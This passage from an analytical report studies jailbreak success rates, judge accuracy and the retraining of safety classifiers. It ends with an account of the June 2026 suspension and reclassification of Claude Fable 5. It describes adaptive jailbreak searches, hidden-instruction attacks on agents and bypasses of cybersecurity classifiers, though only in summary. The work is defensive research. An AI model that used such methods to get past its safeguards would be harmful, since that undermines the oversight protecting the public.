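Many of Franco's requests may also never have faced a classifier trained to stop them. At launch, Fable 5 passed Opus 4.8 certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the copying of models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Most of the ten categories are largely outside those areas. Anthropic also says that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers do not cover fraud, scams or general financial crime. Separate classifiers block some of the topics they leave out, but Anthropic does not say which.

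The success rates of adaptive search differ widely by category:

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Criminal and economic | 11.5% | 2.9% | 11.3% |
| Ethical and social | 8.0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |
| Information and political | 5.4% | 7.3% | 9.7% |
| Child safety | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% |

Cybersecurity stands out because both Fable models did far better there than Opus 4.8. The gap is larger in two subcategories. On the matched set, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 26.7% of attempts involving phishing or ransomware and 21.9% of those involving exploit development. Attacks in these subcategories succeeded three times in total against Fable 5 and never against Fable 5.1. Fable 5's classifiers are a likely cause, since Anthropic designed them to block ransomware and exploit development, but stronger refusal training could have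 had a similar effect.

The low rates also make it unlikely that many of the answers recorded for Fable 5 in this category came from Opus 4.8, which could have happened if Franco's connection had passed blocked requests on to that model. The rates are also consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, since FAR.AI tested only weapons and cyberattacks.

Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded most often outside cybersecurity, in 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation and 31.7% of those involving white-collar crime. Fable 5's worst subcategory was misinformation, at 21.7%. An overall success rate therefore depends on how many requests of each kind a tester includes. Franco's subcategories range from 28 to 599 requests, and the totals give every request equal weight.

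### Five judges and a four-vote rule

During the attacks, an automated scorer flagged answers that looked harmful. A panel of five frontier models then judged each flagged answer, and Franco counted it as a success only if at least four agreed.

The judges confirmed between 20.0% (Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 66.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro) of the answers flagged as successes. An attacker's own scorer can therefore greatly overstate how well an attack works.

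The original panel had three judges and required two votes. One judge confirmed 99% to 100% of the flagged answers, so in practice a single vote from either of the others was enough. With that panel, AI4I counted 901 successes for adaptive search against Opus 4.8 and 477 against Fable 5. The new panel confirmed 667 and 393. The rate for Opus 4.8 fell from 11.5% to 8.5% although its answers had not changed. One count, for iterative refinement against Fable 5, rose from 162 to 177. This is possible because Franco changed the judges as well as the voting rule.

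Franco also calculated the rates on the matched set for every possible voting rule.

| Model | At least 1 vote | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. Opus 4.8 has the highest when one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 has the highest when at least three are required. The judges disagreed on more of Opus 4.8's answers, so the ranking of those two models depends on how doubtful cases are treated. Fable 5.1's rate is 2.2 times Fable 5's when one vote is enough and 5.0 times when all five are required, so lenient judging is unlikely to explain the gap.

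The panel can remove false successes but can't recover harmful answers that the scorer missed, because those answers never reach it. The scorer was the same in every case except the adaptive search against Fable 5.1, where the attacking model scored the answers itself. This may have changed which answers reached the panel.

### How judges compare with people

Judges can agree and still be wrong. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 answers. One judge was a classifier trained to recognize harmful answers, and the other three were small general-purpose chat models. *Precision* is the share of a judge's counted successes that are real, and *recall* is the share of real successes that the judge counts. The last column gives the attack success rate each judge would report for these answers, calculated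 from Gao's figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| Trained classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% |

The two Qwen judges were usually right when they called an answer harmful, but they missed most of the harmful answers. A developer who relied on either would greatly underestimate the danger. Gao ran the chat models in compressed form on a single graphics card and did not tune the instructions to them, so larger models may do much better. The figures do not include the error rates of Franco's panel.

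Gao also found that harmless text around a harmful answer could mislead the chat models. A refusal at the start reversed between 39% and 88% of the chat models' correct verdicts but almost never misled the trained classifier. A judge that gives too much weight to the opening would miss some real successes. Franco read a random sample of the persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1 that all five judges had confirmed as successful, and about a fifth of the answers began with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing before giving the harmful content.

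The opposite mistake is to count every answer without a refusal as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested one class of attack on three small models. Its success rate was 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks, when the judge only searched for refusal phrases. The rate was 2.7%, the lowest of the eight, when a language model checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers reviewed 50 of the answers and found that 31 merely restated the request.

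Judges seem to do better when they follow a structured procedure. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best judge divided each harmful request into smaller questions and scored the answer to each. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and it wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the unsuccessful answers as successes. Its developers had also created the first set, which may have favored it, but it came first on both.

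### Correcting for judge error

Even a small rate of false positives, meaning harmless answers that a judge counts as harmful, matters when few attacks succeed. Suppose a judge with the error rates that Timm and colleagues measured for theirs (76.4% recall and 2.3% false positives) examines an attack that really succeeds 5% of the time:

measured rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

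measured rate = 0.05 × 0.764 + 0.95 × 0.023 ≈ 0.060

In 10,000 attempts, the judge would correctly count about 382 successes, miss about 118, and count about 218 failed attempts as successes. Over a third of the successes it counts would therefore be false. Its reported rate of 6.0% is close to the true rate of 5.0% only because the two kinds of error partly cancel out.

The same judge distorts other true rates differently:

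| True success rate | Measured rate | Share of counted successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.7% | 86% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 75% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 36% |
| 20% | 17.1% | 11% |
| 50% | 39.4% | 3% |

This judge overestimates the attack rate when the true rate is below about 9% and underestimates it when the true rate is higher, so strong and weak defenses look more alike than they are. If attacks succeed 20% of the time against one model and 0.5% of the time against another, the true rates differ by a factor of 40, but the measured rates differ by a factor of only about six.

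Other judges would be less accurate when the true success rate is low. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a group of judges that missed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. MLCommons, an industry consortium, had chosen to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer hazardous answers. At a true success rate of 5%, these judges would report about 40%. The consortium warns against treating its absolute rates as precise, and grades systems by comparing them with a fixed reference. This comparison helps only if the judges make similar errors on each system.

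Adaptive attacks make false successes more likely because they produce several answers per request. If a judge wrongly counts 2.3% of harmless answers as successes, and its errors are independent, a search that collects ten harmless answers has a 21% chance of at least one false success. With five independent judges with FAR.AI's error rates, requiring four votes would almost eliminate false successes but catch only about 66% of real ones. Real judges make some of the same mistakes, so they would probably agree on more false successes than this calculation suggests.

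Gao recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. This corrects for false successes but not for missed ones, and precision changes with the share of answers that are harmful. Gao's trained classifier had a precision of 0.84 when 45% of the answers were harmful. If only 5% were, the same error rates would give it a precision of about 0.24. The reported success rate would then be 20%, and multiplying it by 0.84 would still give about 17%, more than three times the true rate of 5%.

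A better correction uses the false positive rate and recall, which don't depend directly on how many answers are harmful:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For the measured 6.0%, this gives (0.060 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023), or 5%. Small errors in the false positive rate change this estimate substantially. It would be 6.6% if that rate were really 1%, and 2.8% if it were 4%. A tester therefore needs many human-labelled answers from the same models and attacks, particularly answers from failed attacks. Franco has checked only small samples of the panel's verdicts by hand, which found no systematic overcounting, and has not measured how many harmful answers the scorer missed.

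## Experiments in retraining on new attacks

A developer who discovers a jailbreak can retrain the classifier to block it. In experiments published between 2024 and 2026, retrained classifiers blocked nearly all attacks of the kinds they had trained on, usually without refusing many more harmless requests. They did less well against unfamiliar attacks. One company reports that it can finish an update in 16 to 24 hours, but none of the jailbreak experiments measured how long an attacker would then need to find a new jailbreak.

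### The retraining loop

Retraining starts with a successful attack. Developers learn of attacks from bug bounties, customers, their own testers and monitoring. The monitoring can't rely on the classifier alone, because these attacks have already got past it. A slower model might also review answers after users have received them.

A classifier trained on a single example of an attack may learn only the exact wording. The developer therefore has a language model write many variants that apply the same method to other harmful requests. The training data also needs harmless requests written in the same style, or the classifier may learn to block the style itself.

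The developer then retrains the classifier on both the new and old examples so that it keeps blocking earlier attacks. Before release, the developer checks that the new version does block them and doesn't refuse too many harmless requests. If it passes, the developer deploys it and resumes watching for new attacks.

### Rapid Response, 2024

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of retraining on new attacks. They proposed quick retraining as an alternative to searching for a perfect defense, because attackers had publicly broken some of the best published defenses within hours of release. The models they tested are now old, but the experiment separates familiar attacks from modified ones more clearly than most later work.

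The researchers used six classes of automated attack. For each class, they generated a set of attacks to learn from, a test set of the same kind, and a second test set that used a modified version of the attack. The three sets covered different harmful requests. They targeted three chat models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, each protected by the open classifier Llama Guard 2. In these experiments, the classifier read only the request. A language model produced 1,000 variants for each class.

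Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using these examples. The first retrained the classifier on them. The second used text-matching rules to block similar wording, and the third fitted a simple formula to numerical summaries of the prompts. The fourth left the classifier unchanged but showed it the five most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt. The fifth added a reminder to the user's prompt to steer the model away from harmful answers.

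Retraining the classifier worked best. After the researchers had observed one example from each class of attack, retraining cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on modified versions. Text-matching rules cut the rate more than 15-fold on attacks of the same kind, but they lost much more of their effect on modified versions, probably because the wording had changed.

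All five methods increased refusals on a public collection of ordinary chats. Retraining increased them very little, partly because the researchers had adjusted the threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged. The improvement against attacks therefore didn't come from a stricter threshold. However, the training data included harmless chats from the same collection, which probably helped the classifier in this test. Ordinary chats also provide little evidence about how the retrained classifier would treat a chemist or a security researcher.

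The generated variants accounted for much of the improvement. The retrained classifier let through an average of 12% of attacks across both kinds of test without them, and about 1.3% with 1,000 variants per class. The researchers repeated the observed examples to keep the amount of training data the same, so the variety of the examples must explain the difference. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the variants reduced the attack success rate by about 40%, although the trend was not consistent. Many variants did not faithfully reproduce the original attack, so the method can tolerate some bad data.

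The 15-fold reduction was measured on modified versions of attacks from classes the classifier had already been trained on, so it is not evidence of protection against entirely new attacks. The researchers also prepared these versions in advance instead of searching for weaknesses in the retrained classifier, and they did not measure the cost or delay of an update. They note that rapid response is more suitable when an attacker needs many answers over a long period than when a single harmful answer could cause great damage, because in the second case the developer may have no time to react.

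Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) write in *Rapid Poison* that developers now use retraining on new attacks in production, including in Anthropic's safeguards. They also warn that attackers can corrupt the retraining data.

### Retraining in production

The most detailed account of a working retraining loop comes from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company whose classifier screens requests and answers for business customers. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six updates the company made to the classifier from April to June 2026. Three dealt with new ways of disguising harmful requests, and three with harmful topics that the classifier had not been trained to recognize.

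For each update, Sangfor's staff spend about two hours confirming the problem and supplying at least 30 examples. Language models then take about five hours to write roughly 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples. Software takes another three hours to check the labels and select examples, keeping all those that the current classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and only some of the easy ones. Training takes about six hours on eight graphics processors. Two of the six updates needed a further training stage of about eight hours, which raised the total from 16 hours to 24. The same work used to take 40 to 90 hours by hand.

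Sangfor grades each new version with an F1 score, which falls when the classifier misses harmful texts or blocks harmless ones. The new version must score at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat, and its score on any earlier threat may not drop by more than five points. Each version trains from the same starting model on all the data collected so far, so Sangfor can discard a failed update completely.

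Ming and colleagues give separate error rates for two of the threats:

| Threat | Harmful requests blocked, original version | After retraining | Harmless requests blocked, original version | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| A new way of disguising requests | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

In the second case, the attack success rate hardly changed because the original classifier already blocked nearly all attacks in the new style. It also blocked two-thirds of the harmless requests in that style. Retraining improved its ability to distinguish attacks from harmless requests, a benefit that attack success rates alone would not show.

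Sangfor's loop dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months without staff taking over. It failed twice on the other one, an attack class that the models writing the training data handled poorly. Attackers may still have been able to find variations that worked on threats that passed Sangfor's tests. The 16 to 24 hours exclude the time before anyone noticed the threat. Sangfor's automatic search for new harmful topics alerts staff only after finding a group of at least 30 similar conversations, so many harmful requests may get through before then.

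Automatic detection can fail altogether when harmful requests look ordinary. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a small classifier that flags prompts unlike its training data and then updates itself on them. It typically reached its best defense against a new attack after two update steps. But when Ming and colleagues tested the method on Sangfor's threats, it never flagged prompts on two of the three new harmful topics, so it never learned to block them.

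### Training attackers and defenders in turn

Developers can retrain a classifier without waiting for real attacks. In alternating training, an automated attacker searches for prompts that beat the current classifier, the classifier trains on them, and the attacker then searches for weaknesses in the new version. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) describes an early form of this method, in which one model generates examples in several languages and a classifier learns from those it gets wrong.

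In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier this way for 20 rounds while their attacker added new methods to its collection. They kept some families of attack out of training and used them to test successive versions of the classifier. The earliest saved version labelled 54% of these unfamiliar attacks as safe, and the last labelled 26% as safe. The final rate was 49% when the attacker's collection stayed fixed, and 38% when it grew without feedback from the current classifier, so new attacks and feedback both seem to help. The researchers fixed the test prompts in advance, and an adaptive attacker would probably have succeeded more often.

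Harmless examples made up 90% of the training data in each round, and half of them used the same disguises as the attacks. The final classifier passed nearly all ordinary questions but blocked 20% of a set of harmless requests about sensitive subjects. A version trained without the disguised harmless examples blocked 41% of that set, and one trained without any harmless examples blocked 75%. Those two versions also caught more attacks, probably because they were more likely to block any request.

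A similar approach can protect AI agents, which use tools to act for a user. An attacker may try to redirect an agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads. In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) alternated between improving an attacker and improving the classifier-like guard that approves each action. They changed the guard's written instructions but not the underlying model. In tests with five attempts per task, the attack success rate fell from 78.4% without a guard to 14.1% with the trained guard, and the agents still completed more than 85% of harmless tasks when no attacker was present. The result is more convincing because the test attacker was a different model from the one used in training.

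Man and colleagues also found that explaining a refusal can help the attacker. In one comparison, attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time when the guard gave no explanation, 39.3% when it followed hand-written rules for explaining its decisions, and 31.1% when it followed learned rules. Retraining may therefore need to cover what the guard tells users as well as what it blocks.

Alternating training is limited because the defender can practice only against the attacks its opponent produces. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft trained an attacker against a chat model's own refusals instead of a separate classifier. The model became safer and remained useful, but the attacker came to use a narrower range of attacks, and two published remedies did not fix this. A related problem is that a defense trained only against the newest attacker can become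 vulnerable to older attacks again. Man and colleagues guard against this by retaining attackers from earlier rounds.

Qi and colleagues provide stronger evidence that this kind of robustness may not carry over to a different attacker. They attacked four chat models that other researchers had trained alongside automated attackers. With a limit of 60 queries per request, their own attacker succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests and needed three to 21 queries on average.

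The judge can create a similar problem if the same model decides which attacks succeed during both training and the final test, because the defender may only have learned to satisfy that model. *Peer Pressure* (2026) therefore uses separate judges for the two stages, built by different groups from different data.

### Low rates on old attacks and high rates on new ones

A retrained classifier can block almost every known attack and still miss most new ones. The last of the six threats in Sangfor's results was a new way of disguising requests. The classifier's F1 score on that threat rose only from 58 to 69 over the first five updates, which dealt with other problems, then reached 97 after the sixth update, which trained on it. Just before the sixth update, the classifier scored at least 93 on every threat it had already trained on, so a test limited to those threats would not have revealed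 its weakness on the new one.

The average over all traffic can hide the same weakness. Suppose that 95% of attacks are old and succeed 1% of the time, while 5% are new and succeed 60% of the time:

overall success rate = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.60 ≈ 4%

The developer would measure a success rate of 4%, but someone who used only new attacks would succeed 60% of the time. As attackers abandon methods that no longer work, the overall success rate will rise even if the classifier stays the same.

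In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that adaptive attacks beat most of the published defenses it tested.

Extra attempts alone can greatly increase an attacker's success rate. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested a defense that adds safety instructions to each request and has the model review its own answer. They did not retrain anything, so their study doesn't measure the effect of an update. On one small model, the defense held fixed attacks to a 9.7% success rate, but an attacker with ten attempts per request reached 45.0%. In a sample of 100 requests, the attacker still succeeded on 41 when it could not see the model's replies, so most of the rise came from repeated attempts rather than from learning from the replies. The defense also raised the refusal rate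 for harmless requests that resembled harmful ones from 9.6% to 19.6%.

### Comparing the cost of a jailbreak with the cost of an update

To tell whether retraining favors the developer, a researcher would need to measure the resources an attacker uses to find a new jailbreak after each update, the resources the developer uses to make the next update, and the delay before that update takes effect. The delay should start when an attacker first uses the jailbreak, because the time taken to notice it matters as much as the time taken to retrain.

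Comparing only the costs of retraining and attacking can be misleading. Sangfor's main training stage uses 48 GPU-hours, or about $144 at an assumed price of $3 an hour, before wages and data-generation fees. FAR.AI's estimates for finding a jailbreak in Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro are of the same order, but a large developer can afford to spend far more per round than an attacker. How long the attacker can use each jailbreak matters more than these costs.

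If one attacker starts a new search as soon as an update blocks the last jailbreak, the share of time for which a jailbreak is available is:

share of time exposed = delay / (search time + delay)

The table applies this formula to Sangfor's fastest and slowest automated updates and its slowest manual ones. These delays exclude the time needed to notice the attack. The search times are illustrative, although 30 hours matches how long the one high-risk discovery in Anthropic's finished system took.

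| Time to find a new jailbreak | 16-hour delay | 24-hour delay | 90-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 73% | 80% | 94% |
| 30 hours | 35% | 44% | 75% |
| 200 hours | 7% | 11% | 31% |

Faster updates help most when jailbreaks are already hard to find. If a search takes only six hours, even a 16-hour update leaves the system exposed most of the time. Anthropic predicted that its own classifiers would be exposed on 10 to 20 percent of days. For a developer with a total delay of 24 hours, each search would have to take at least 216 hours to keep exposure to 10 percent, or 96 hours to keep it to 20 percent.

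Real attackers could make these figures worse. Several searching at once would find the next jailbreak sooner, and one who kept a few in reserve could switch to another as soon as an update blocked the first. An update that stops unfamiliar variants is much more useful than one that blocks a single method, because it may also block the jailbreaks held in reserve. A redesign, such as Anthropic's move to classifiers that evaluate the whole exchange, may stop variants more thoroughly but usually takes longer than retraining. A developer can also avoid exposure by keeping the model offline until the update is ready, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but legitimate users then lose access too.

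The jailbreak experiments measured only parts of the comparison between updating a classifier and finding the next jailbreak. Ming and colleagues measured the labor and most of the delay of an update, but not the search for the next jailbreak. Peng and colleagues measured neither the update nor the search. Qi and colleagues ran attackers from different stages against classifiers from different stages, with up to 60 queries per request. The attacker saved at a middle stage beat the earliest classifier on 84% of requests, which shows the danger of leaving a classifier unchanged. But a success rate within 60 queries doesn't show how long it would take to find a universal jailbreak.

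Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, came closer by measuring both sides in computing power. They trained classifiers of many sizes on tasks such as recognizing spam, then repeatedly retrained them on attacks against the current version. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. The researchers then estimated how much computing an attacker would need to keep a 2% success rate as the defender did more retraining. Their results roughly follow this pattern:

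attack computing ∝ (retraining computing)^s

Howe and colleagues found that *s* was below 1 for every model size in their main comparison, so the attacker gained when both sides doubled their compute. If *s* were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would only double the amount the attacker needed. The attacker's advantage was smaller against larger models, and the researchers suggest it might eventually disappear if the trend continues.

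The exponent describes how fast the required computing grows, not which side needs more. One retraining protects against every attacker, while the attack's computing was measured for a single text. In one of the spam tests, an attack that used a millionth of the computing needed to build the original model succeeded about half the time. Retraining with ten times as much computing as that attack cut the success rate to below 10%. The main attack required access to the classifier's inner workings, so an attacker without that access would need a different amount of computing.

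These gains depended on how closely later attacks resembled those in training. Howe and colleagues found that retraining on a strong attack also protected against a weaker one. Larger models kept most of their protection against a slightly altered form of the same attack, but no model reliably resisted a more heavily altered form. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured the compute needed to bring the attack success rate down to 10% without losing more than two points of ordinary accuracy. No classifier of any size reached that target after training only on a weaker attack.

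*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that larger models take more compute to attack, partly because each query uses more, but are not correspondingly harder to jailbreak.

Researchers could fill the remaining gap by repeatedly updating a jailbreak classifier, giving a new group of attackers the same tools after each update, and recording the queries, hours and detections before each group's first success. If the search time rose over several rounds, it would mean that successive updates were making the classifier harder to beat. If it stayed the same, each update would delay attackers by only the same few hours or days as the one before.

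## The retraining of Claude Fable 5's classifier, June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier that blocks dangerous cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the old classifier, and the US government had responded with export controls that led Anthropic to take the model offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The case is a rare public account of a developer retraining a classifier already in wide use and of the effect on users. It doesn't add to estimates of the resources an attacker needs to find a jailbreak, because the technique did not come from an automated search.

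### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 together with Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its safeguards had to keep attackers from using those abilities. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

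The Amazon researchers' prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the findings. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the model or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined.

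On June 12, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone but kept its other models online.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the behavior in the Amazon report. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards. On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organizations. The government had lifted the controls on both models by June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1.

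Anthropic has not said how long it took to retrain the classifier. The 18 days from the order to the lifting of the controls also included the review and the government's tests and decision, so they don't measure how quickly Anthropic can retrain one. Sangfor's updates took 16 to 24 hours, but Sangfor didn't need a government's permission to release them.

The suspension cut off legitimate users too. The British MP Tom Tugendhat said that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. When the model returned, the retrained classifier also blocked more harmless requests than before.

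### The safety margin

Many cybersecurity requests could come from either an attacker or a defender, because both need to find weaknesses in software. In a follow-up post in July, Anthropic divided requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, developing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
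| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can also find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, responding to an attack | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The *safety margin* is the set of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway. It overlaps heavily with the low-risk category and includes some benign requests. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and warned in its launch post that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users.

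An invented example shows how the margin limits a jailbreak. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and dangerous ones score at least 60. If the threshold is 60, a disguise that lowers scores by 25 points brings a dangerous request from 80 down to 55, and the classifier lets it through. If the threshold is 30, the classifier still blocks that request. The disguise then works only on requests that originally scored below 55, none of which is dangerous. However, the lower threshold also blocks every undisguised request that scores between 30 and 60.

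The larger margin would not help if the disguise made a dangerous request look exactly like an ordinary one, because the score could then fall from 80 to 10.

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by the behavior they elicit. A *minor* jailbreak elicits behavior inside the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous behavior just beyond it. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak gets the model to do something specific that is clearly dangerous. A *universal* jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful behavior. At the end of June, Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 to be minor.

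### The dispute over the Amazon report

Most public information about the government's reasons comes from press reports and officials' posts. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter did not specify the national security concern, and officials gave evidence only verbally. SiliconANGLE, summarizing the Journal story, reported that Jassy told officials that Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information that could help with cyberattacks.

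There was a reasonable case for acting quickly, because Anthropic thought the underlying model too dangerous to release to the public without strong safeguards, and someone had bypassed them within days. A narrow bypass can also be a first step toward a broader one. According to SC Media, the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours and extended it to some multi-step tasks after about two days. The institute did not complete a long malicious task, and it cautioned against using these times to measure robustness. SiliconANGLE initially linked the export controls to that test, but Anthropic later attributed them to the Amazon report.

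Anthropic replied that the technique had given the researchers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. In its tests, weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

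The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the outputs in the Amazon report were not especially dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have obtained more dangerous outputs from Fable 5 on a harder target. A tester could check by applying the technique to flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but does not describe such a test.

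The exploit code also complicates Anthropic's description of the bypass as routine defensive work. Its June 12 statement mentioned only the identification of minor, previously known flaws, and Anthropic first mentioned the exploit in its June 30 account. In its July post, Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The definition of a minor jailbreak is broad enough to include one such demonstration, particularly if weaker models can also write the exploit. But the output was closer to what the classifier is meant to stop than the June 12 statement suggested.

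Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the cybersecurity company Luta Security, read the Amazon findings. *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026) reported her saying that they were not a jailbreak, because the prompts asked for help that defenders need. She also thought that restricting the model would harm national defense. Her judgment carries weight because she had seen the evidence and did not work for Anthropic, although Anthropic chose to show it to her.

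Part of this disagreement is about what "jailbreak" means. If a jailbreak is any prompt that gets help the safeguards are meant to block, the Amazon technique qualifies, because Anthropic deliberately blocked some defensive work. If the help also has to be dangerous, Moussouris may be right. A larger safety margin makes such disputes more likely, because more bypasses lead only to harmless answers.

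Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, was also concerned that AI companies might become less willing to discuss possible weaknesses with the government. Retraining depends on somebody reporting the jailbreak, so a developer that expects a report to lead to a recall has less reason to invite reports or share them.

### What "over 99%" measures

Anthropic's figure is the share of cases in which the new classifier blocks the specific technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic does not define a case or say how many it tested. By the rule of three, it would have needed about 300 independent tests without a failure to put the true failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Anthropic also does not give the old classifier's block rate for the same technique, so the figure does not show how much the retraining improved the classifier.

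An attacker also does not necessarily succeed when the classifier fails to block a request. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help with a cyberattack. If so, an attacker would gain little by repeating the technique until an answer got through.

The more serious limit is that attackers can change the technique. Anthropic has not published a success rate for modified versions, and Peng and colleagues found that retraining protected much less well against modified attacks than against attacks of the same kind. An adaptive search like the UK AI Security Institute's would look for weaknesses in the new classifier and would not have to start from the Amazon technique. The 99% figure does not estimate how many queries such a search would take.

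A classifier that recognizes the behavior behind the technique, such as searching code for flaws, should be harder to evade with variants than one that recognizes only the wording, but it will also block programmers who search code for good reasons. Anthropic says it trained the new classifier to target the behavior, and the extra blocks during routine coding and debugging are consistent with that.

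Those extra blocks also make the 99% figure harder to interpret, because the new classifier may merely be stricter. Anthropic did not publish the two versions' block rates at the same false positive rate. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the old and new safeguards were both extraordinarily strong, but that does not show how they differ.

### Harmless requests blocked since June

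Anthropic has never published how many more harmless requests the classifier blocked because of the June retraining. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 handed a request to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure covers biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity, and includes requests that the classifiers correctly blocked.

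A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK treated the 5% as a false positive rate and reported significantly more blocks of legitimate security work. The 5% figure and the practitioner's experience can both be true. If 4% of all sessions involved security and the classifiers interrupted three-quarters of them, security work would add only three percentage points to the overall figure, but a security professional would be interrupted in most sessions.

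Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1. Some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model also reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. That comparison is a poor measure of the June update, because the retraining made the classifier stricter after launch. Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to block a request than those of Claude Opus 5, a model with weaker cyber abilities, and Anthropic has kept a wide safety margin.

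Some of the reduction came from a change in the rules rather than a more accurate classifier. Fable 5.1 lets any user search for flaws in source code, the code programmers write. It still blocks searches in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software, because attackers are more likely to have only the compiled version.

In its June statement, Anthropic described the Amazon technique as essentially asking the model to read particular source code and fix its flaws. Less than three months after the suspension, Anthropic therefore allowed most of the behavior that had led to it. The new policy also permits some inputs that demonstrate a flaw, as long as they are not working exploits. The 99% figure applies to a classifier with stricter rules, and a new test of the same technique on Fable 5.1 would partly measure how often the model does something it is now supposed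 to do.

### Jailbreaks found since June

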